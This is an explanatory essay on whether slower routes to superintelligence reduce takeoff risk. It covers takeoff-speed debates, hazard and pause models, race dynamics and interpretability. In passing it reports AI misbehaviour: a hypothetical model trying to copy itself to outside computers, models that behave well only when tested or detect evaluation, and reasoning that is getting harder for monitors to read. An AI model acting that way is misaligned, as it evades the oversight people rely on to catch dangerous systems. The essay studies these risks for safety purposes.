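# Whether slower routes to superintelligence would reduce takeoff risk

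## What a slower route and takeoff risk mean

Superintelligence is AI, or another kind of mind, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers who worry about it disagree over which method will produce it, when it will arrive, and how quickly ability will rise in the final stage. Many people hope that a slower route would be safer. Whether it would be depends largely on what "slower" means, because people use the word for at least three things, and a world can be slow in one sense and very fast in another.

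The takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to superintelligence. Many writers call its starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the whole range of human intellectual work. Takeoff risk is the chance of an irreversible catastrophe during this period, above all a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has a reliable way to measure it, and guesses about the broader risk from advanced AI vary widely. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, the forecaster Sempere (2023) guessed around 10% for "doom", thought that estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong, and reported meeting someone who said 96% by 2070.

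Present-day AI depends mostly on two inputs, compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the chips and computing work that developers use to train, run and study models. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods, and one way to track it is by how much less compute a given task needs each year. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* multiplies the two to get effective compute. If a developer buys four times as many chips, and new methods reach the same result with a third of the compute, effective compute rises twelvefold.

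An overhang is unused compute, or unused algorithms, that would let capability jump once a restriction ends or an insight arrives. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for five years while factories keep making chips. The chips pile up, and when the law lapses, a developer can start a run many times larger than any before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* raises this worry about a moratorium on large training runs.

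### Three things called slow

It is easy to confuse a late start with a long takeoff. A timeline is the time from now until a given capability arrives, while takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances after that. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, makes the same distinction. Here are two invented worlds, with years counted from today.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives | year 5 | year 20 |
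| Superintelligence arrives | year 11 | year 21 |
| Length of the takeoff | 6 years | 1 year |

Superintelligence arrives ten years later in World B than in World A, but World B has the faster takeoff. People in World B have twenty years to prepare before human-level AI arrives, then one year to study it before something much stronger replaces it. People in World A have five years to prepare and six to study it. Someone who asks for "slower AI" could reasonably want either world.

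Sources disagree about whether slower takeoffs are more likely to come with longer or shorter timelines. In the Planned Obsolescence essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra expects them to come with longer ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly guesses that if full automation of AI research comes only by 2045, the takeoff after it will probably be slower than if automation had come early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, because the compute overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later. Since there are reasons on both sides and no takeoff has been observed, it seems safest not to infer timeline length from takeoff speed, or the reverse.

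The second thing people call slow is a gradual takeoff, which can mean one that takes many years or one without sudden jumps. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon admits to having long thought "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, when many people who used the phrase meant a smooth one. Raemon wants people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to come sooner because AI would be feeding back into AI development all along, not only at the end. Tom Davidson's model has no sudden jumps but takes only about four years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it goes from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them in about three years, and reaches significantly superhuman AI within another year.

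The length of a takeoff also depends on how one defines its start and end. Cotra remarks that both "AGI" and "superintelligence" are hard to define, and that people who use an easy definition of AGI will report a longer takeoff because they start counting earlier. Cotra would rather watch physical technology. If AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, then fit into one calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while little changes in the physical world, and then technology that would have taken humans centuries appears within months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs factories and robots as well as software, so the same change takes years, and people outside the AI companies see it coming.

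In the third sense, a route is slow because its method of building a mind needs a great deal of labour or compute. How long it takes depends on how much of each is available. A method that needs 50,000 person-years of writing and checking would take 500 people a century. It would take 50,000 people one year if the work divided cleanly, which it rarely does, and software that can do part of the writing would shorten the time further. Similarly, if a method needs a thousand times today's supply of compute, and supply grows tenfold every three years, the method is nine years off. The amount of labour or compute needed also doesn't determine how fast the system improves once it is built. A project can take decades of effort to reach human level and then go far beyond it in a month.

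### Larger effects, sooner

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known claim about slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI "has a larger impact on the world, sooner", which sounds like a paradox. Three years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, went through the essay line by line and then debated it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

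Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so it grows by just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. A "slow" takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging more than six times the present rate before output first doubled in a single year.

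If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner. Weaker AI would already be remaking the economy in 2034, whereas in a fast takeoff it would not have changed much by 2038 and nearly everything would happen at the end.

Yudkowsky objects that nobody is entitled to treat the date of superintelligence as fixed, because it depends on how cognitive ability grows with better designs and more compute, which is what the two sides disagree about. He would draw the slow curve so that it begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks, climbs gently, and reaches its own high point later. For example, the fast world might have superintelligence in 2030, while the slow world has its first striking effects in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040. AI's large effects would then come later in the slow world. Christiano did not address this in the conversation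 that followed.

Both drawings are coherent, but they answer different questions. Christiano's suits someone who has a date in mind and wants to know what the years before it will look like. Yudkowsky's is better for choosing between routes, because changing the method changes the date. Christiano is still right on an important point, that a gradual approach first puts strong but not yet overwhelming systems into the world, where people can test them and governments can react. The Astral Codex Ten summary adds a drawback of a slow takeoff, which is that many companies and states compete and no single party is in a position to get everything right.

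The disagreement about graphs rests on a disagreement about weaker systems. Christiano expects AI at some point to double the speed of the whole field of AI research, even after accounting for bottlenecks. Another doubling might follow six months later, then another three months after that. If the intervals kept halving exactly, all the later doublings would fit into twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...). Real limits would break this pattern at some point, but the example shows that a takeoff can have a precursor at every step and still be over quickly.

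Yudkowsky grants that precursors will exist but denies that they must matter much. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where each neutron sets off a certain average number of further neutrons, called the multiplication factor. Piles with factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical in design, but over 10,000 generations the first reaction shrinks to about a 22,000th of its starting size while the second grows about 22,000-fold. A self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold, in which case the model from a month earlier would have shown very little sign of it. Christiano answers that a system just short of the threshold would already be valuable, so somebody would have built it, invested in it and used it to speed up research. Neither could name an observation before the end that would settle the matter, so it is hard to hold either view with much confidence. Christiano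 gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output is the right thing to watch. Regulation might keep self-driving cars or AI-designed medicines off the market for years after they work, so growth could stay near 5% a year until the catastrophe. This is a reason to distinguish a takeoff in capability from a takeoff in impact, and to define takeoff by capability, as above.

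Christiano defends the view that takeoff will be gradual, but thinks some ways of going slower would produce a hard takeoff, one that is sudden and steep. Christiano considers this "very likely" if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

### The routes

A route is the kind of method that produces superintelligence. The leading companies now use deep learning. They train large neural networks on data or tasks, and the networks develop abilities that nobody wrote in. In hand-engineered AI, people explicitly design and write the knowledge or reasoning methods.

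Other routes start from the brain. One would copy the human brain's learning algorithm without copying any particular person, producing what the researcher Steven Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. Brain emulation would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run it as software. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to begin this way. Human enhancement would make people more intelligent, for example through genetic selection or implants, and those people might increase intelligence further or build better AI.

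Hand-engineering covers two very different projects. In the first, people write down knowledge one entry at a time. The standard example is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team tried to enter the facts and rules of common sense into a computer in a formal logical language, including such facts as that people stop buying groceries when they die. The work is immense, and a person can read any entry.

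The second project is to write a seed AI, a program that improves its own design. The hard part is finding the insight into how intelligence works on which to build it, and the program itself might be short. Early arguments about AI risk were mostly about something like this. Sempere recalls that they involved either AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that predicts its surroundings perfectly and picks the best action, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an earlier program of Lenat's that could revise its own rules of thumb. Sempere questions how many of the old worries, including self-improvement, apply to deep learning.

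These two forms are slow in different senses. The Cyc form is slow because it takes so much labour, and its abilities would presumably grow about as gradually as its store of entries. A seed AI might be slow only because nobody finds the insight for fifty years. Once somebody does, a short program could run at once on all the hardware produced in those fifty years, much as in World B. An argument for the safety of hand-engineering that relies on both Cyc's readable entries and a seed AI's late arrival treats two different approaches as one.

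### Comparing like with like

A comparison of routes can also mislead by setting a weak system against a strong one. A comment on Sempere's post called GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, "wildly more safe" than a seed AI at the same level of capability. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that GPT-3 was not an AGI, so the two were not at the same level. A fair comparison would set a general AI from deep learning against a general seed AI, both hypothetical, or GPT-3 against the narrow programs that people would have written on the way to a seed AI. A modest language model is safer than a new superhuman AI whichever route produced either of them, so the difference in safety isn't evidence for either route.

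Bensinger allowed one exception. If the weaker systems on some route could themselves avert the danger, their safety would matter a great deal. But anyone making this case has to present it as an argument about useful tools along the way.

We should therefore compare systems of equal capability. This is hard because abilities do not fall on a single scale. For example, a program may be able to prove theorems but not hold a conversation. For takeoff risk, systems should probably be matched on the abilities that would be dangerous if their aims were wrong, such as planning, deceiving their operators, breaking into computers or designing their own successors.

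The effect of the route needs to be separated from the effect of delay. If hand-engineered AI arrived in 2070 and turned out safer than deep learning would have been in 2030, forty more years of safety research might explain the entire difference. Comparing the two routes with the same preparation time isolates the effect of the route, while changing only the arrival date for a single route isolates the effect of delay.

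This raises three questions. The first is whether delay lowers takeoff risk by itself, whatever method is eventually used. That depends partly on whether danger builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability (a state hazard) or with each advance to a higher one (a step hazard). The second is whether the route matters, so that a hand-engineered mind would be easier to control than a trained one, or would take off more slowly, given equal capability and preparation. The third is whether the benefit would last if another method replaced the one being held back. If governments hold back deep learning to gain twenty years, and brain-like AGI arrives after six, the delay is only six years, and much of the safety work from those years may concern a kind of AI that nobody is building any more.

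## How extra time could make a takeoff safer

For many years, people who feared that AI might destroy humanity mostly hoped to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. Few of them seriously considered getting everyone to build more slowly. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the first full case for considering it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which examined the reasons people gave for dismissing the idea. Slowing down can mean spending less on AI in general, moving people and money from dangerous research to other research, or halting some kinds of work until developers have good reason to think them safe.

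Grace thinks people probably can't avoid AGI forever, and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. But each year of delay gives the world eight billion person-years, so a delay could be worth a lot even if only a tiny part of that time goes into something useful. Grace guesses that slowing AI in the near term is a good idea, and is more confident that people had dismissed the idea without much thought.

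### What the time would be for

The most direct use of extra time is safety research. This includes alignment, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down for this reason. He had come to think that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, partly because AI progress had sped up so much since about that summer. He argued that developers also had to improve their models more slowly, so that prevention could keep up.

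Institutions also need time to respond. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a government needs three years to write a law and start enforcing it, a one-year takeoff is over before the law takes effect. A six-year takeoff leaves enough time to pass a bad law and then fix it.

There is some evidence that institutions can hold back a valuable technology. Grace lists nuclear energy, gene drives, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine case shows that a long delay is possible, but it gives little reason to trust regulators to use one well. Grace argues that regulators who understand little about a field can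 still slow it down, since obstructing something takes less skill than making it work. That may be right, but making a takeoff safer would also require someone to make good use of the delay.

Extra time would also help people act on warnings. Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to copy itself onto outside computers. The company might need two months to work out what happened and another three to find a fix, and a regulator might need a year to make other companies adopt it. If superintelligence is six months away, only the first company benefits. Grace points out that public opinion can turn quickly when evidence piles up, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the covid pandemic, so evidence gathered during a one-year delay might persuade people to allow several more years. However, extra time won't produce these warnings if a model behaves well whenever people test it.

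Finally, extra time could help governments reach agreements. Relations between them change fairly often, so each extra year brings another chance of a deal. Grace adds that countries can end up with similar restrictions without a treaty, as happened with human cloning, though the commercial incentives for AI are probably much stronger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, talks of a total market of $30 trillion.

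Slowing development does not guarantee any of this. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint as separate factors in developing AI safely. Restraint leaves more time and compute for the other two, but a company could slow its capability research for a year and spend all the freed compute on serving customers.

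### Danger per month and danger per step

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come from making a dangerous transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, because the total risk grows for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk, because the danger spikes during the event or soon after it.

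A takeoff can involve both state hazards and step hazards. A model already in use carries a state hazard because it might turn against its operators, and it has more chances to do so the longer they run it. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows carries a step hazard.

A hazard rate is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The monthly rates over a longer period add up to a total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

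How step hazard responds to slowing depends on how it varies with speed. Let v be the speed of progress in capability levels per month, and suppose that the step hazard per month is k × v^b, where k and b are constants. Crossing G levels takes G/v months, so

total step hazard = k × v^b × G/v = k × G × v^(b − 1).

If b = 1, speed doesn't affect the total, because halving the speed halves the monthly hazard but doubles the number of months. If b = 2, halving the speed cuts the monthly hazard to a quarter, so the total falls by half even though there are twice as many months. If b is below 1, slowing down increases the total. State hazard grows with time whatever the value of b, because a slower developer spends longer at each level.

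Suppose there are twelve levels to cross, the state hazard is 0.005 a month, and the step hazard is 0.02 a month at full speed.

| Speed | Months | State hazard | Step hazard if b = 1 | Total if b = 1 | Step hazard if b = 2 | Total if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Half | 24 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Quarter | 48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

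With b = 1, going at a quarter of full speed raises the chance of catastrophe from 26% to 38%. With b = 2, half speed is safest, with a 21% chance of catastrophe, but slowing to a quarter eliminates the entire reduction in risk.

Nobody has measured b for AI. A value of 1 makes sense if each new model is a separate gamble with the same odds whenever it happens. A value above 1 makes sense if hurrying worsens the odds of each gamble, for instance because a company starts training the next model before its staff understand the problems in the last one. Hurrying probably does worsen the odds for companies in a race, so b is probably above 1, but we don't know whether it is 1.1 or 3.

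### When faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find the same rule with a more general model of technology in *Existential Risk and Growth*, using ζ in place of b. Leaving policy aside, speeding up in their model lowers the total risk from developing new technology when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument, however, is about state risk, and it favours speed. Suppose the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will come sooner or later at any speed. If it eventually falls fast enough, quicker progress means fewer years at dangerous levels of technology. Stopping for good makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard of the present level continues forever. They imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The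 hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because wealthy people lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to protect. Risk could then rise and later fall as technology advances, and growth would bring the safer period sooner. The abstract of a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a qualification from the newer version that agrees with the table above. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

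This is a real objection to slowing all technology, but a weaker one to slowing AI capability while safety work continues, because acceleration in the basic model speeds up everything that affects the hazard, including protective technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out this limit and give a case in which acceleration is disastrous. In that case, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If technology stays constant at 1, the total hazard over all time is 1, and the chance of survival is 37%. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total is 2 and the chance falls to 14%. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the total is infinite and survival is impossible.

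How much a slower takeoff would help depends largely on whether protections improve as time passes or as AI becomes more capable. Laws, treaties and public understanding mostly take time, which favours a slower takeoff. Safety research depends on both, because researchers can learn some things just by having more time to work but others only by studying more advanced models.

### A model of learning first

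In the economist Li Gan's model, presented in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of a delay depends on how much safety research people do during it. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

An AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed they get 45%, 50% and 5%. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives, so four times the compute doubles the speed, and stronger models make the research up to ten times faster still. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against all later hazards:

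hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan assumes step hazard is proportional to speed (b = 1), so moving slowly cannot lower the hazard directly. The benefit of extra time must come mainly from building up S before the dangerous models arrive.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both that the hazard would stay at or below a ceiling of 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability would arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without any safety research, the most advanced model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, making a catastrophe within a month about 94% likely. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

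Even if all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan uses as a reference. The whole reduction would then take 17.2 of the company's 30 months (18 months for the full-speed takeoff plus 12 months of delay). If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive, the reduction would take all 30 months and leave no compute for building anything. At any lower productivity, it would be impossible to keep both promises.

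In the plan that Gan studies most closely, "learn-then-replay", the company stops improving its models for the first 12 months and puts everything into safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so 12.5% of the new total equals 50% of the old one. With that share it can repeat the full-speed path exactly, a year late, and use the rest for safety research. Customers receive nothing until month 30.

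If safety research is as productive as the reference, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times that productive. At 0.69 times, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and the full-speed figure would be above 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value of their AI services over five years, all of it before month 30.

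These numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and from Gan's own assumptions, not from measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 12 months of allowable delay. It also judged that the 75% would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models that system as a one-year pause at the start, and works backwards from the drop in risk to get the reference productivity. For the risk to fall from 75% to 40%, each month of safety research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

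A different guess here would change the result considerably. If the group had said 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give a productivity a little over 0.4 times the reference, and no plan could keep both promises at the same ceiling. The 75% full-speed risk matters less. Gan reruns the scenario with risks of 25, 10 and 5%, which are closer to some other forecasts and to surveys of AI researchers, and the minimum productivity stays the same as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.

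Another assumption is that what researchers learn from early models also protects against much stronger ones. If half of this knowledge loses its value as capability rises, learn-then-replay works only if safety research is more productive than in the reference case. Slowing can even do harm if safety research produces nothing. One rule Gan examines reserves so much compute for customers and safety research that capability research gets only 7.7%, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. When safety research produces nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company runs dangerous models for longer. A pause can behave differently, because compute keeps growing during it.

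### When a month is worth waiting

Gan also gives a simple test for whether a short pause is worthwhile. Let m be the safety knowledge that a month adds, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. If the company afterwards continues along the same path as before, a month of pause reduces the total hazard by about

m × A − w.

At the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As the takeoff proceeds, the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead, so the value falls and turns negative just before month 16.

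At full speed, AI covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months of the takeoff, which contain three quarters of the hazard. A warning at the capability midpoint would leave a government about three months to respond, far less than most legislatures need to pass a law.

This suggests pausing early, but Grace mentions an argument for waiting. If safety research works better on more advanced AI, and a developer can delay for only so long, it may be best to delay later. Gan tests this with a one-year pause in which the company moves its capability research compute to safety. If safety research stays equally productive throughout, pausing at once is best and lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If it becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start is month 9, but that still leaves a 27% risk, compared with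 30% for pausing at once. So in these cases, whether the company pauses and spends the time on safety research matters much more than exactly when it starts.

In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives more weight to the harms of waiting. He considers the interests of people alive now and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People who wait will still grow old and die, which a superintelligence that went well might prevent. On this view, even a fairly high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers can work with the actual system.

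If launching a superintelligence today carried a 40% risk of killing everyone, a rough calculation suggests that waiting a year would improve each person's chance of survival if it lowered that risk by half a percentage point. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, which is a generous assumption. Launching now then gives each person a 60% chance of survival. Someone who waits a year has a 99.25% chance of living to see the launch, so the risk at launch must fall to about 39.5% to keep their overall chance of survival at 60%.

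If safety research is anywhere near as productive as Gan assumes, delay easily meets that threshold, and even people who care only about those now living should want some of it. They should stop waiting when another year no longer lowers the risk by that much. People who also count future generations have reason to wait much longer, since losing a few years to delay is minor compared with losing the whole future to a catastrophe.

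State hazards also come from outside AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the timing of deployment as a trade-off between the risk of deploying a superintelligence and the risks people face while they wait. Natural disasters add almost nothing to the risks of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are stronger reasons to hurry, but a year of exposure to them would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to offset a fall in takeoff risk as large as the one in Gan's scenario.

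### How much delay a rival allows

If a developer slows down for too long, a rival will reach the dangerous capabilities first, perhaps with less care. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. The model's 12-month deadline comes from the second estimate.

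If the deadline is shorter, safety research has to be more productive. With the same ceiling, the minimum productivity, as a fraction of the reference level, is 17.2 months divided by the time available. If the leader can delay by only 6 months, it has 24 months in all, and the minimum rises from 0.57 to 0.72. With 36 months of delay, it falls to 0.32. Gan reports that Amodei hopes for "a year or two" from slower capability gains and thinks that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right about both, a modest delay could help a lot.

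The rival may also have reasons to slow down. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players start with ten units each. Building AI uses up one unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes the other's ten units, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both could hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a player does better to build whatever the other does if the chance is below 45%, and better not to build if it is above 90%. The payoffs are invented, but the game shows how evidence of danger can make an agreement easier, by moving players out of the range where building is always the better choice.

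Private companies in one country face a similar problem. In a companion model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three competing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan chose the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model is not independent evidence of how strong competition is. Still, the reason for racing is plausible. Each company gets the whole benefit of pulling ahead and bears only part of the added danger.

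Voluntary commitments so far do little about this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties or speed limit, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Amodei's later proposals go further. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company now winning the race. This is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

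The AI Futures Project itself doubts that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Lifland (2026) responds for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

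## Whether hand-engineered AI would be easier to understand and align

Rob Bensinger thinks humanity was unlucky to get deep learning, and he gave three reasons in the exchange under Sempere's post where he objected to comparing GPT-3 with a seed AI. AI started working well early, which left less time to learn about alignment. It worked without anyone gaining much new insight into how reasoning works, so researchers learned little from the advances about how to direct a mind. The methods that worked are also more opaque than most earlier AI, which makes it hard to see how anyone would align such a system even in principle.

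These complaints are separate, and someone could accept one without the others. Only the last two are about the method.

### Early success without insight

"Early" here means earlier than people at MIRI expected. According to Bensinger, MIRI in about 2010 had no confident view of how AI would arrive, but it expected progress to need at least some new insight into intelligence. It did not think the most likely path was to slightly alter an old, failed method and add far more compute, which is roughly what happened. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) quotes Nate Soares's 2021 observation that fifteen years earlier, people had thought AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs, and that nearly all of those barriers had since fallen.

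So AI probably did come early, but this is little reason to favour hand-engineering. If somebody had written a working seed AI in 2012, alignment researchers would have had even less time. The complaint is an argument for a very long delay. According to the same essay, AGI would still be the largest single risk if it were 50 years away, because even the minimum of alignment work could take longer than that. News that it was 200 years away would be a reason to feel "outright optimistic".

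The complaint about insight matters more for choosing a route. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly describes modern AI engineering as building and training enormous networks without needing to understand minds. The essay argues that the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim unless people develop a science of artificial minds.

Suppose a team did discover how reasoning works and wrote a program based on the discovery. The team would know why each part was there, how the program formed plans and where it stored its goal, and could change the goal by editing a line. This would be an advantage over trained networks, whose developers can't do anything like this.

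But understanding how a system reasons does not tell anyone what goal to give it. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an agent, is an extreme example. Its definition takes only a few lines and fully specifies how it chooses actions. It picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward, but the definition does not include what the designers hoped the reward would stand for. A team with a complete theory of reasoning could still have most of the alignment problem left to solve.

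Insight into how AI works would also help people build more powerful AI. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* lists this as one of its obstacles, and predicts that a science of AI would make AI more powerful long before it let anyone solve alignment. The problem is worst for a seed AI, because the insight needed to understand the system is also what is missing to build it. Alignment researchers might therefore get the theory they wanted only months before somebody ran the program.

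In a comment on the essay, one reader objects to the idea that AI became less scientific once there was real machine intelligence to study, saying that earlier theories were judged mostly by their proposers' status. That seems too harsh on the older research, some of which led to working programs. But nobody ever wrote a general reasoner by hand on which to test a theory of general reasoning. Deep learning gave researchers a system before it gave them a theory, and without it they might have had neither for a long time.

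### How opaque trained networks are

A programmer who wants to limit what a hand-written program does can look for the relevant code and write the limit there. Developers of a neural network instead write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. MIRI complains that this mostly lets developers act on "behavioral proxies" for what they want. For example, they can reward answers that look honest, but they can't write honesty into the network. Some proxies are also unavailable, because nobody can safely collect real examples of an AI killing people to train against.

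Amodei agrees that AI systems are opaque. He has written that outsiders are right to be concerned when they learn that developers don't understand how their own AI works, and that this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also thought recent advances might let developers fix this before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

Since then his own company, Anthropic, has given up some of its ambition. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity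 into text are doing better, and Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on them, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The need for such tools has grown because developers can learn less from what models write. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading this reasoning once partly made up for not understanding how models work internally, but it may be getting less effective as models become more capable.

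Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a study of models that can tell when someone is evaluating them, and called the pursuit of near-complete understanding basically useless. The method that worked was to record the model's internal activity on two prompts and subtract one record from the other. If the prompts differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, the difference roughly indicates how the model represents being tested. Researchers can use it without knowing what the rest of the network does.

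The evidence about single neurons, the smallest parts of a network, is more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the standard view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and on that count roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic researchers also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

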